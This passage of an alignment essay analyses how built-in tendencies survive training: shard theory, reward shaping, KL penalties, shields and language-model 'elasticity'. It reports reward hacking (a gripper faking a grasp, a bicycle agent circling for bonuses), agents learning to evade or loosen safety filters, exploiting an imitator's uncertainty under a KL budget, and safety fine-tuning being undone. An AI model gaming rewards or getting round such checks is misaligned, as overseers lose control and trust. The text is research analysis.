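Byrnes also thinks that desires can differ from rewards, as his example of cigarettes shows, but he worries more than supporters of shard theory do about where this will lead. They see it as partly good news. People care about their friends and children rather than about stimulating their own reward circuits, so values that differ from the reward can be worth having.

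Developers also have much more control over an AI's rewards than parents have over a child's, so they can reinforce cooperative behaviour early. But they can reinforce the wrong thing. One robotic gripper, trained on human approval, learned to place its hand in front of the camera so that it seemed to be holding an object. Supporters reply that human values also grow out of imperfect rewards, so critics who think the method must fail in AI have to explain why it often works in people. One possible explanation is that people live among others of roughly equal ability, who can often catch them cheating.

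### Can genes point at a concept?

The case for learned values also rests on Turner's (2022) argument about genes in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Before training, a developer who wants an AI to value trees cannot write a rule that counts the trees in the AI's world model, because nobody knows which part of the network will represent trees, or how. Similarly, a person's concept of death forms during life, so genes cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid. But genes can attach a reaction to a simple face detector, because the nerves from the eyes are in predictable places.

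Turner concludes that the inborn machinery behind human values is fairly simple and that learning supplies most of the complexity. A possible objection is that everyone's concept of a person might form in about the same place in the brain, where genes could target it. Turner answers that people blind from birth still care about others, even though their brains are organised very differently.

Turner first put the chance that genes can access several interesting kinds of thought at under 4%. He raised it to about 8% after a conversation with another researcher, then later lowered it to 3%, partly because of an old dispute about instinct. In that dispute, the psychologist Daniel Lehrman used Kuo's work to trace a chick's pecking back to movements it makes inside the egg. This is only weak support for Turner's view, because a response can have a long developmental history and still appear reliably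 without anyone teaching it.

Byrnes accepts that genes cannot point directly at learned concepts, but in his 2025 essay he suggests that they can do so indirectly. In his account, simple inborn circuits respond to human faces, voices and touch. While these circuits are active, the brain trains a second detector to recognise people from other evidence. The training stops when nobody is present, but the detector keeps working, so just thinking about someone in pain can trigger the innate reward or discomfort behind compassion.

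In his example, he is offered a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for destroying a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would ever find out, and the aliens might not have faces, but he would refuse because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant. An AI penalized only when people caught it doing harm would not have that reason to refuse.

If Byrnes is right, a fairly simple innate signal can attach a drive to a complicated learned idea. That would avoid the main obstacle Turner describes, but the mechanism is still a hypothesis about the brain. A commenter on Turner's essay compares a similar idea to imprinting, in which a young animal learns what to follow from a few crude cues. Such a system can learn the wrong target if something else has the same cues.

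Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers a related failure, in which an AI has compassion but its moral circle contains the wrong set of beings. The few kittens in Kuo's study that killed rats spared only the kind they had grown up with, which shows how narrow a learned boundary can be. Byrnes also worries that human honesty and helpfulness may depend on a balance of power that would not exist between people and a superintelligent AI. If a system has such virtues but also wants to bring about certain outcomes, that desire might eventually crowd out the virtues. Any of these failures would undermine Hinton's hope that an AI mother would preserve her instinct.

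Some critics of shard theory object that human values are partly heritable, which seems to give genes a larger role than the theory allows. But mathematical ability is heritable too, and the genome is unlikely to encode mathematics. Genes could affect both values and mathematical ability by changing how parts of the brain learn. One participant in the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory from behaviour genetics, adds that innate rewards change as the body develops, as when sex drive rises at puberty. The intrinsic cost in LeCun's design cannot change, so it would be more rigid than the drives it imitates.

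### What evolution is being compared with

Evolution is sometimes compared to a training run, with people as the trained model. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but many people use contraception and few try to have as many children as they can. By this analogy, developers should expect an AI to end up with different goals from the ones they trained it for, and they would have little assurance that a drive they trained into it would last.

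Pope criticises this comparison in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, an essay in the shard theory series. Natural selection shaped people's values only indirectly, by selecting genes that set up the brain's rewards and ways of learning. Each person's values then developed through experience. Developers adjust an AI's weights directly in response to what it does, so Pope compares AI training with learning during a single human life. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety, describes this approach as central to shard theory. If Pope's comparison is right, people's lack of interest in having as many descendants as possible says little about whether an AI will value what its developers reward.

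Defenders of the comparison can reply that any selection process shapes only the features it tests. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see, but deer have trouble telling orange from green, so tigers can still look bright orange to people. AI training could likewise improve the behaviour that developers measure while other features turn out in unexpected ways. This reply doesn't depend on genes, so Pope's criticism doesn't apply to it, but it also shows less. It gives developers a reason to expect surprises without showing that an AI's goals in particular will be bad.

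Byrnes and LeCun treat the genome mainly as a source of rewards, which implies that AI developers should work on designing better rewards. On this view, humans are evidence that some set of rewards can produce kindness. But Byrnes warns that those rewards might work only for someone who grows up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed, which would be very hard to arrange for an AI.

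If Turner is right, the genome is more like an architecture with a learning procedure and a few simple rewards. Developers may then not need to write a complicated drive for kindness, but they would have to take great care over what an AI experiences and in what order. The biology does not settle which view of the genome is best, because genes contribute to rewards, the layout of the brain and some ready-made responses, such as a mouse fleeing.

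None of these comparisons fits a language model very well. On Byrnes's account, a newborn's cortex has almost everything to learn and keeps receiving rewards throughout life. A language model, by contrast, already has habits from pretraining when fine-tuning begins, and its reward model usually stops scoring its outputs once it is released.

### The questions that divide them

Part of the disagreement is theoretical and concerns how optimization affects a reward, a starting policy or a fixed constraint. LeCun expects a system that minimizes a cost function within guardrails to stay within them, while Byrnes expects the optimization to find flaws in the guardrails. Formal results on rewards and penalties can show when each expectation is justified.

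It is also unclear whether language models revert towards their pretraining when developers train them further, and whether early training lasts longer than later training. Shard theory gives some reason to think early training does last longer, because early values can influence which experiences a system seeks, but an ordinary language model does not choose its own training data.

The sides also disagree about whether an AI that can modify itself would keep its original goals. Hinton expects a caring AI to protect its care for people, and there are general arguments that agents protect whatever goals they have. That tendency would also make a badly chosen drive hard to remove.

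## What optimization does to a reward, a starting policy and a fixed constraint

Parts of the dispute between LeCun and Byrnes over guardrails have mathematical answers, which depend on where a developer puts the built-in tendency. A tendency built in as a bonus in the reward can leave the learner's final behaviour unchanged or distort it permanently. One built in as a habit in the starting policy can survive almost intact or nearly vanish, depending on one number the developer chooses.

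### Bonuses that wash out

Reinforcement learning is slow when the reward comes only at the end of a long task, so developers often add bonuses for progress. They call this reward shaping, after the animal trainers' technique. In an example from Brown University lecture notes (2024), a dog learning to fetch slippers earns rewards first for going into the closet, then for picking up the slippers, and then for bringing them. The notes add that an owner can keep adjusting the rewards during training, but that this may not be practical with a robot.

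A badly chosen bonus can lead an agent away from the intended task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an AI agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres and earned the bonus again on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The developer gives each state a score *F*, and the bonus for moving from one state to the next is

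*g* *F*(next) − *F*(now).

Here *g* is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step it waits. Ng and colleagues proved that adding these bonuses leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever scores the developer picks.

Suppose a learner can move between two states, A and B, with *g* = 0.9, *F*(A) = 1 and *F*(B) = 0. Moving from A to B brings a bonus of (0.9 × 0) − 1 = −1, and moving back brings (0.9 × 1) − 0 = 0.9. If the learner starts at A and circles forever, its discounted bonuses are

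−1 + 0.81 − 0.81 + 0.66 − 0.66 + … = −1.

If it stays at A instead, it gets −0.1 at every step, which also adds up to −1. If it moves to B and stays there, it gets −1 once and then nothing. The total is always minus the score of the starting state, because every later score is added once and subtracted once. The learner can't change where it started, so the bonuses don't favor any path over another.

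With a plain bonus of 1 for entering A instead, circling from A earns 0.9 + 0.73 + 0.59 + …, or about 4.7. If the learner could also go from A to B and then to a goal that gives a reward of 3 and ends the task, that route would be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the learner would do better by circling forever. Under the other scheme, with a score of zero for the goal, reaching it is worth 1.7 and circling is worth −1. Reaching the goal is therefore better by 2.7, the same margin as with no bonuses.

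Klassen notes that the values of all policies shift by the same amount, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the developer knows more about the task, any other change to the reward may alter the best policy, apart from multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why these bonuses have so little lasting effect. It compares a learner that receives them with one that receives none but starts with its value estimates raised by *F*. Given the same experiences, the two make identical corrections to their estimates. They also choose actions with identical probabilities, as long as their choices depend only on differences between values, as they do in almost all common methods. The bonuses therefore amount to a first guess about how promising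 each state is, which experience then corrects. Still, if the starting values are too low, the time a learner needs to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

In practice the benefits seem modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that on a humanoid robot, such bonuses sped up learning only slightly more than ordinary ones, but were less sensitive to how large the developer made them. Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, added such bonuses to a game-playing program that normally gets a reward only when the game ends.

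The guarantee is weaker with several learners. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* explains that the bonuses change how the learner explores but not a game's equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If a game has several equilibria, exploration could affect which one the players reach, so even this kind of bonus might have a lasting effect.

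### Bonuses that last

A developer who wants a drive to survive training needs a plain bonus or penalty. LeCun's intrinsic cost is of this kind, since it penalizes the agent at every step when its battery is nearly empty and never reverses the penalty later. The reward is similar for pigs that find rooting rewarding. It would cancel out only if evolution had made a pig lose as much reward when it stopped rooting as it gained when it started.

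A drive that lasts for this reason can also distort the task if it is large enough. If the bonus for entering A were 0.5 instead of 1, circling would be worth about 2.4 and the learner would go to the goal. An observer would see no sign of the drive, but it would still be in the reward, and the learner would circle if the goal's reward fell far enough.

### How much of a habit survives a KL penalty

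A habit in the starting policy has no reward of its own, so if the reward favours something else, training without any penalty for change should eventually remove it. A KL penalty preserves part of it, and a short derivation gives the exact amount. Let *p*₀(*a*) be the starting probability of an action *a*, *p*(*a*) its new probability and *r*(*a*) its reward. With a penalty of strength *b*, training tries to maximise

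Σ *p*(*a*) *r*(*a*) − *b* Σ *p*(*a*) ln[*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)].

Now define another policy,

*q*(*a*) = *p*₀(*a*) e^(*r*(*a*)/*b*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for *r*(*a*) and substituting it into the first expression gives

*b* ln *Z* − *b* Σ *p*(*a*) ln[*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)].

Training can't affect the first term. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of *p* from *q*, which is never negative and is zero only when *p* and *q* are the same. The best policy is therefore *q*, and each action's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(*r*/*b*). *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) interprets policies of this form as resembling the result of Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior belief.

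Suppose a habit starts at 99% and an alternative that earns 1 more unit of reward starts at 1%. With *b* = 1, the alternative's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.01 × e, or about 0.027, and the habit keeps about 97% of the probability. With *b* = 0.1, the alternative's weight rises to 0.01 × e^10, or about 220, and the habit keeps only about 0.4%. The habit and the alternative are equally likely when *b* is about 0.22. Further training does not change the policy once it reaches these values. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the final policy as halving *b*, so a developer can't tell whether a penalty is strong without knowing the size of the rewards.

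The strength *b* works rather like the weight *w* in the pigeon model, except that the pigeon's innate pull grew as the bird earned more food.

An action whose starting probability is exactly zero never appears, because e^(*r*/*b*) then multiplies zero. But language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability, which protects a habit much less than zero would. At *b* = 0.1, an answer that starts at one in a million and gets a reward 2 higher than the habit's will end up with more than 99% of the probability, if training finds it. A model that learns only from answers it happens to produce has about a 90% chance of never producing this one in 100,000 tries, so a habit can survive because training stopped too soon.

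### Exploiting an imitator's uncertainty

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a less obvious weakness, which is that a KL penalty is reassuring only if people trust the starting policy. A language model's starting policy is an imitation of people, and an imitator gives some probability to things they would never do, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out. If it gives such an action a 1% chance, the trained model can take that action 1% of the time without any penalty.

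Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each of these programs, there is a second one that behaves identically until something happens that has never happened before, and then pursues the reward by any means. Past data fit both equally well. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it keeps at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. A trained agent could then switch to the second program's behaviour, and the switch would add about 14 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) to its KL divergence from the imitator. After that, it could go on maximising the reward with almost no further increase.

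The bound does not depend on how safely the people behaved, and it barely depends on how much data they provided. With more data, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a 2023 language model, in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive. A separate program scored each reply from 0 to 1, and an empty reply counted as neutral, scoring 0.5. They first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but it stopped restraining the teacher once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, and with a stronger penalty the teacher never learned much. So they gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

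With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early in the conversation to switch to silence, and the student fell silent too. With 10 nats, the teacher also moved towards silence but could not fully sustain it. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Lengthening the conversations while keeping the total budget the same did not make the silences rarer, and with 20 nats it made them more common. A small average penalty per word is therefore a poor guide to how far a model's behaviour has changed.

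The experiment is good evidence that a simple unwanted behaviour can incur only a small KL penalty, but weaker evidence for the theorem's more alarming prediction. Silence is simple for reasons that have little to do with its high score, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge they did not confirm that the best policies for maximising reward tend to be simple. Nobody can build their ideal imitator, though they argue that more careful reasoning should bring future models closer to it.

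They also propose a remedy, a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the human data assigns to it. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. An action that the people would never take stays at zero with high probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and staying close to human behaviour could also limit what a very capable system achieves.

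The result suggests that a KL penalty will best preserve a built-in restraint, such as a habit of refusing some requests, in familiar situations. In a new situation, the starting model may give the opposite behaviour enough probability for training to amplify it.

### Hard and soft limits in a network's design

Each detector in a convolutional network covers only a small neighbourhood of an image, and training cannot widen that area. A vision transformer doesn't have this restriction. It cuts the image into patches, and in each layer several "attention heads" set how much information each patch takes from every other patch. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced a transformer in which each patch initially takes information from nearby patches, though training can change this.

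In the first ten of the model's twelve layers, each head combines attention based on a patch's position with attention based on its content. A gate, σ(λ), sets the share given to position. The researchers started λ at 1, which gives position about 73%, and aimed the positional attention at neighbouring patches. Training could then change both the gate and the area each head attended to.

After 300 passes through a large set of labelled photographs, the average gate had fallen in all ten layers of their small model. In layers 6–10 it fell to about zero, so the network made almost no use of position there. In layers 1–5, some heads kept a high value. The researchers also measured the distance to the patches each layer attended to, and found a slightly different pattern. The first and last of these layers moved furthest from the initial local arrangement, while the second stayed most local.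 The two measures can disagree because a head can widen its positional attention, or select nearby patches based on their content.

The ConViT heads that stayed local may have done so because local detail is useful, not only because they started that way. An ordinary transformer, with no built-in preference for nearby patches, also became more local early in training, and its lower layers stayed that way. But ConViT ended training more local than the ordinary transformer, so its starting arrangement had some lasting effect.

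The network did better when it could unlearn its built-in locality than when its local attention was frozen. Trained on a tenth of the photographs, the flexible version got 59.7% right, compared with 54.3% for the frozen version and 47.8% for an ordinary transformer. Trained on all the photographs, the flexible version got 82.2%, while the frozen version fell slightly behind the ordinary transformer, at 78.6% against 79.1%. The built-in tendency helped most when there was little data to learn from.

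In an earlier experiment, *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) removed a hard limit partway through training. They trained a convolutional network, which allows only certain connections, then converted it into an equivalent network without that limit and continued training. The connections that the limit had ruled out never made up more than 8% of the total size of the weights, by their measure, compared with about 97% in a network that had never had the limit. The earlier they removed the limit, the further the network moved from its convolutional form. Networks converted after about 20 passes through the data ended up more accurate than the convolutional network they came from.

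The contrast between 8% and 97% exaggerates how strongly the old arrangement held, because the converted network started with zeros on its non-local connections, while the unrestricted network started with random values on all its connections, most of which were non-local. The experiment does show that a network can stay close to a built-in arrangement long after the rule that imposed it is removed.

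Later researchers have found similar flexibility useful with other starting structures. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) reports that training changed transformers' initial attention patterns, which imitated convolution, when they did not suit the task. *Procedural Core* (2026), a study of building useful structure into a transformer's initial weights, suggests that other training methods might preserve that structure better.

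Much of the recent work concerns built-in symmetry. A network for recognising three-dimensional objects, for example, can be designed to always give the same answer whichever way an object is turned. This is harmful if the direction an object faces helps to identify it. It may also make training harder even when the symmetry is exact, a possibility that *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) investigates. In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026), Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues let each layer depart from the symmetry by an amount it learns during training. They proved that, if training converges, the departure shrinks to zero where the data are exactly symmetrical but can remain where they are not. The strictly symmetrical network recognised 68% of objects, whether they were rotated or all aligned the same way. The flexible one recognised 80% of rotated objects and 90%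 of aligned ones.

*Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) loosens the symmetry constraint during training with an extra input signal that fades to zero by the end. The finished network is strictly symmetrical again, so the constraint survives because an engineer chose to keep it. Engineers can make that choice for locality and symmetry because they can write both as exact restrictions on a network's weights, but nobody has shown how to do this for honesty or concern for people.

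### Shields and the preferences behind them

A filter outside the learner can enforce a rule without changing the learner, as the cage did for the baseball-playing chickens. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed such a filter, called a shield. They compute it before training, using a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can either offer the learner only safe actions or replace any unsafe action the learner chooses.

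A shield has to block actions before they make a violation unavoidable. In one example, a learner controls the valve on a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield stops the learner from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. In a driving simulation, a car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small simulated world where the shield guards against an opponent's worst moves, so the agent can focus on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid being caught.

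What a robot learns from a blocked action depends on how the developer scores it. Suppose the robot tries to take a dangerous shortcut, and the shield sends it along a safe road with a reward of 8. If the developer assigns that reward to choosing the shortcut, the robot has no reason to stop choosing it. If the developer punishes the choice, the robot may learn to avoid it, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case.

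Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied learning when something else, such as a filter, can change an agent's actions. They proved that the objective behind Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, leads to the policy that would be best without the filter. Such a learner has no incentive to get round the filter, but it could behave dangerously as soon as someone removed it. Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward take the filter into account, so they may find ways to avoid triggering it or steer towards situations where it is less restrictive. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter.

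Newer shields relax some of the original requirements. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows a small, fixed risk and guarantees nearly the best reward possible within that limit, if the developer knows the parts of the environment that matter for safety. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns about the environment while the agent is running, but the agent may then have to take risks to collect the data the shield needs. The adaptive shield in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) hides past measurements from the agent because the agent could otherwise select evidence that makes the shield more permissive.

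These results don't remove the need for the shield. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out that an agent that keeps exploring after it has finished learning may still break the safety rule, and that the reward and the rule may concern different things. For example, a car's reward might depend on arriving with enough fuel, while the rule concerns only collisions. The paper also warns that a shielded agent may break the rule if the shield's model of the world is wrong. Modeling a water tank or a small grid is feasible, but nobody has a comparable model of everything that could make a chatbot's answer harmful.

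### Tendencies that the reward does not touch

Many habits make no difference to the reward. The Brelands' dancing chicken, for example, got its food whether or not it scratched while it waited. Under the KL formula, two actions with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting policy, however weak the penalty is. Suppose a chatbot opens 90% of its answers with a compliment, and its developer rewards only correct answers. If correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to open with a compliment, the rate will stay at 90%.

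A behavior that is neither rewarded nor punished can still change if it correlates with one that is. Suppose that 10 of every 100 answers are correct, and only 5 of those open with a compliment, compared with 85 of the 90 incorrect ones. Strong training for correctness alone will leave almost nothing but correct answers, so the share that open with a compliment will fall from 90% to about 50%.

Real networks also depart from the formula because the same weights produce many behaviours, so training one behaviour can disturb another. Developers also often use weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that training does not maintain. The 2019 experiment on removing the convolutional constraint did not use weight decay, so its networks had less pressure to lose an old arrangement of weights than many others.

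A shield can protect a tendency from training in another way. If the shield always blocks an action, and the learner updates its estimates only for actions it carries out, its estimate of the blocked action never changes. Any attraction the action had at the start will remain when the shield is removed.

| Place of the tendency | Predicted fate under long training | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: bonus of the form *g* *F*(next) − *F*(now) | Erodes | A single learner trains long enough to find the best policy |
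| Reward: plain bonus or penalty | Persists as a drive and may compete with the task | The learner keeps receiving it; its size determines whether it changes behaviour |
| Starting policy, no KL penalty | Erodes if the reward opposes it | Training tries the alternative often enough |
| Starting policy, with KL penalty | Competes, and settles at a fixed share | The share depends on the reward difference divided by *b*; protection is weaker in new situations |
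| Architecture: hard limit | Persists | Engineers keep the design |
| Architecture: soft preference | Erodes where it does not help | Training can change it and has enough data |
| Filter outside the learner | The rule holds, but the preference behind it may persist | The filter stays on, and its model of the world is accurate |
| Any learned habit that the reward does not touch | Usually persists | It is not tied to behaviour that the reward changes, and weight decay does not remove it |

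## Whether further training pulls language models back to their pretraining

According to the KL formula, training should leave a habit alone if it doesn't affect the reward. Some researchers think language models are less stable than this, and that a fine-tuned model tends to revert to what it learned in pretraining, which further training can trigger. This is the closest parallel in AI to the Brelands' instinctive drift, with pretraining corresponding to instinct.

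McCoy and colleagues proposed an earlier form of the idea in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They argued that language models' mistakes are easier to understand if we remember that the models learned by predicting the next word. One of their tests used rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. When the correct solution is an unlikely sentence, a model may produce a more ordinary one instead. They also thought it remarkable that a next-word predictor could decode rot-13 at all. The finding is now mostly of historical interest, because models in 2023 usually answered without a long stage of reasoning. It also concerns a pull within a single answer, whereas the Brelands' pigs lost a skill over weeks of training.

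### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues, in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024, revised 2025), called the tendency elasticity and described two sides of it. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour when developers fine-tune it. Rebound is a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to that behaviour quickly when trained in the opposite direction, and faster the more fine-tuning it has had. Their formal definition of elasticity is weaker than the name suggests. It requires only that a simple procedure, using far less data than the fine-tuning did, can bring the model back to within a fixed distance of its pretrained state.

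Ji and colleagues base their theory on the link between prediction and compression. A compression program can use a language model's predictions to store text in fewer bits. A token that the model gave a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a token that it gave a probability of one eighth takes 3. Learning to predict a dataset is therefore equivalent to learning to compress it. The theory treats the model as a compressor with limited room that has to handle the pretraining data, the alignment data and a small new dataset together. The model gives each possible continuation a weight equal to its average frequency across the datasets, with larger datasets counting for more.

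If the pretraining data are *k* times as large as the alignment data, then as the new dataset grows, the model's compression of the alignment data changes about *k* times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that the frequencies in each follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few continuations are very common and most are rare.

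Ji and colleagues compare a model trained on a large and a small dataset to two springs joined end to end. Each spring represents a dataset, its stiffness represents the dataset's size, and its stretch represents the change in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset. If one spring is 100 times as stiff as the other and someone stretches the pair by 101 millimetres, the weak spring stretches by 100 millimetres and the stiff one by 1. Likewise, fine-tuning on new data mostly disturbs what the model learned from the small dataset.

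### The tests of resistance and rebound

To test resistance to fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers to new prompts, which continued the fine-tuning, and a later copy on an earlier copy's answers, which reversed it. With Llama2-7B and Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers, reversing from the second copy to the first gave a training loss of 0.1589, while continuing from the first to the second gave 0.2018. A lower loss means the model predicted the answers better.

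Training the later copy on the earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. The smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance, but the earlier copies may have written more predictable answers, which would lower the loss too. The later copy had also had more training by the time the comparison began.

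To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and measured how often the models still wrote positive text. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers to questions. Models trained on more positive examples started with a higher rate of positive text, but that rate fell faster and ended lower. The fall was steep at first and then levelled off. They interpret this as rebound towards the pretrained state followed by resistance to leaving it.

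The early fall was steeper in larger models, among versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also steeper in copies of TinyLlama that had been pretrained on more text, from 0.1 trillion tokens up to 3 trillion. Most of the models were small, though the same pattern appeared in an extra test of one with 72 billion parameters. A steeper fall may not mean a stronger pull from pretraining, since larger models may learn more from each new example, whether it moves them toward their pretrained behavior or away from it.

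### What the springs leave out

The theorem describes a model that learns from all its data together, but developers train language models in stages. Suppose a million pretraining passages show compliance with some kind of request and 10,000 safety examples show refusal. A model trained on all of them shuffled together should refuse about 1% of the time. But developers train on the safety examples last, and the finished model may refuse nearly every time. The theorem cannot explain why such a small dataset has such a large effect, so it is a poor guide to how quickly the effect will disappear.

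Ji and colleagues also interpret a rise in their measure as worse compression, but they define the measure as a constant minus the compressed length, so a rise should mean better compression. As printed, the theorem shows that the model's compression of the smaller dataset is more sensitive to new data, but not that it gets worse.

Training on negative reviews is a poor test of whether pretraining pulls a model back, because the reviews themselves push the model in the same direction. A model that has learned to write positive reviews will write fewer of them after training on negative ones, whether or not its pretraining pulls on it. The levelling-off is ambiguous too, since a model that already writes mostly negative reviews has little left to learn from more of them. Ji and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training on negative reviews first, and found a rebound again. This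 shows that the rebound isn't specific to positive text, but the second set of reviews still pushed the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

Models trained on more positive examples ended with lower scores, which is hard to explain even by comparing them to a spring. A spring's pull depends only on how far it is stretched, so a model trained on 10,000 positive examples should fall to the same score as a model trained on 1,000 and behave like it from then on. Since the more heavily trained models ended lower, the score must leave out something about a model's history that affects how it learns next.

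The comparison with the Brelands' animals has a further weakness. The pigs began to root while their trainers were still rewarding them for carrying coins, whereas the models lost their training when researchers switched to training them for something else. A closer parallel would be a model that refused dangerous requests less and less often while its developers kept rewarding it for refusing.

### A pull or a thin layer

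Fine-tuned behaviour might be easy to undo even if nothing pulls the model back towards its pretraining. If fine-tuning adds only a thin layer over what the model already knows, almost any large disturbance could damage that layer and expose what is underneath. The thin-layer and pull explanations both predict that a little opposing data will undo a lot of fine-tuning. They differ on what happens when the new data are neutral, and on whether anything in the model keeps pulling it back.

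Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, worked out how supervised fine-tuning changes the probability *a* that a model gives an aligned answer. They split the change into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

−*a* Σ *g*ᵢ² + (1 − *a*) Σ *h*ᵢ²,

where *g*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* coming next in an aligned answer, and *h*ᵢ is the same for a misaligned one. The sums measure how narrow each set of answers is. If every aligned answer continues with the same token, the first sum is 1, and if they divide evenly among ten tokens, it is 0.1.

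Suppose 90% of a model's answers are aligned and all continue with the same token, while the misaligned answers are split evenly among ten tokens. The rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89, which pushes strongly away from alignment. If the aligned answers are also split evenly among ten tokens, the force is only −0.08. If just 10% of the answers are aligned, and both kinds are split among ten tokens, the force is +0.08 and pushes towards alignment. The force opposes whichever behaviour dominates, and the pretrained state does not appear in the formula. If the new data match the model's own answers exactly, the rebound force cancels the force from the new data and nothing changes.

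The experiments fit this symmetry. Huang and colleagues trained some models on safe answers and then unsafe ones, and others on misaligned answers and then harmless ones. Both groups quickly returned to their starting behavior, however long the first stage had lasted. Models also lost safety faster when the safe answers they were trained on all followed one template than when those answers varied in style.

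This last result held when the second stage used Alpaca, whose general instructions have little to do with safety. But the researchers had already trained every model on the same Alpaca data to teach it to follow instructions, so this was not a neutral test of the spring account. The second stage returned the models to familiar material, and it is hard to say how much of the lost safety came from that.

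They also found that training can still affect a model after it has been reversed. They trained models in one direction, reversed the training until the score was back near its original level, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models learned the second time. The mice that resumed licking within a few trials after ordinary extinction showed the same kind of faster relearning. Huang and colleagues point out that a pull towards pretraining does not explain this, because if it did, models with equal scores should have behaved alike.

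The best evidence against a built-in pull comes from Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small networks on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several equivalent ways. They then deleted half of the rules and continued training on sequences generated from the rest. The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules, but could still interpret one when it appeared earlier in a sequence. Their internal representations of the deleted rules hardly changed at first, and decayed only after many times more training.

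The two changes depended differently on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. With a rate three times as high, the networks stopped using the deleted rules in about a third of the time, as expected if every adjustment pushed the same way. The representations decayed in about a ninth of the time, as expected from a random walk, whose typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Luo and colleagues conclude that noise in the training gradually degraded the representations and that nothing in the data favored either removing or preserving them.

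The weights kept moving away from their pretrained values for as long as the researchers trained them, whereas a spring would have limited how far they could move. When the researchers added an artificial pull towards those values, it restricted the movement and could preserve the representations. The deleted rules also stayed out of use while training on the reduced grammar continued, whereas the Brelands' pigs went back to rooting during continued training.

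A network trained on English and French gave similar results. When it was trained further on English alone, it had almost stopped producing French well before the hundredth step. If the researchers reintroduced French at that stage, the network recovered it immediately. If they waited until its internal handling of French had begun to decay, it relearned the language much more slowly.

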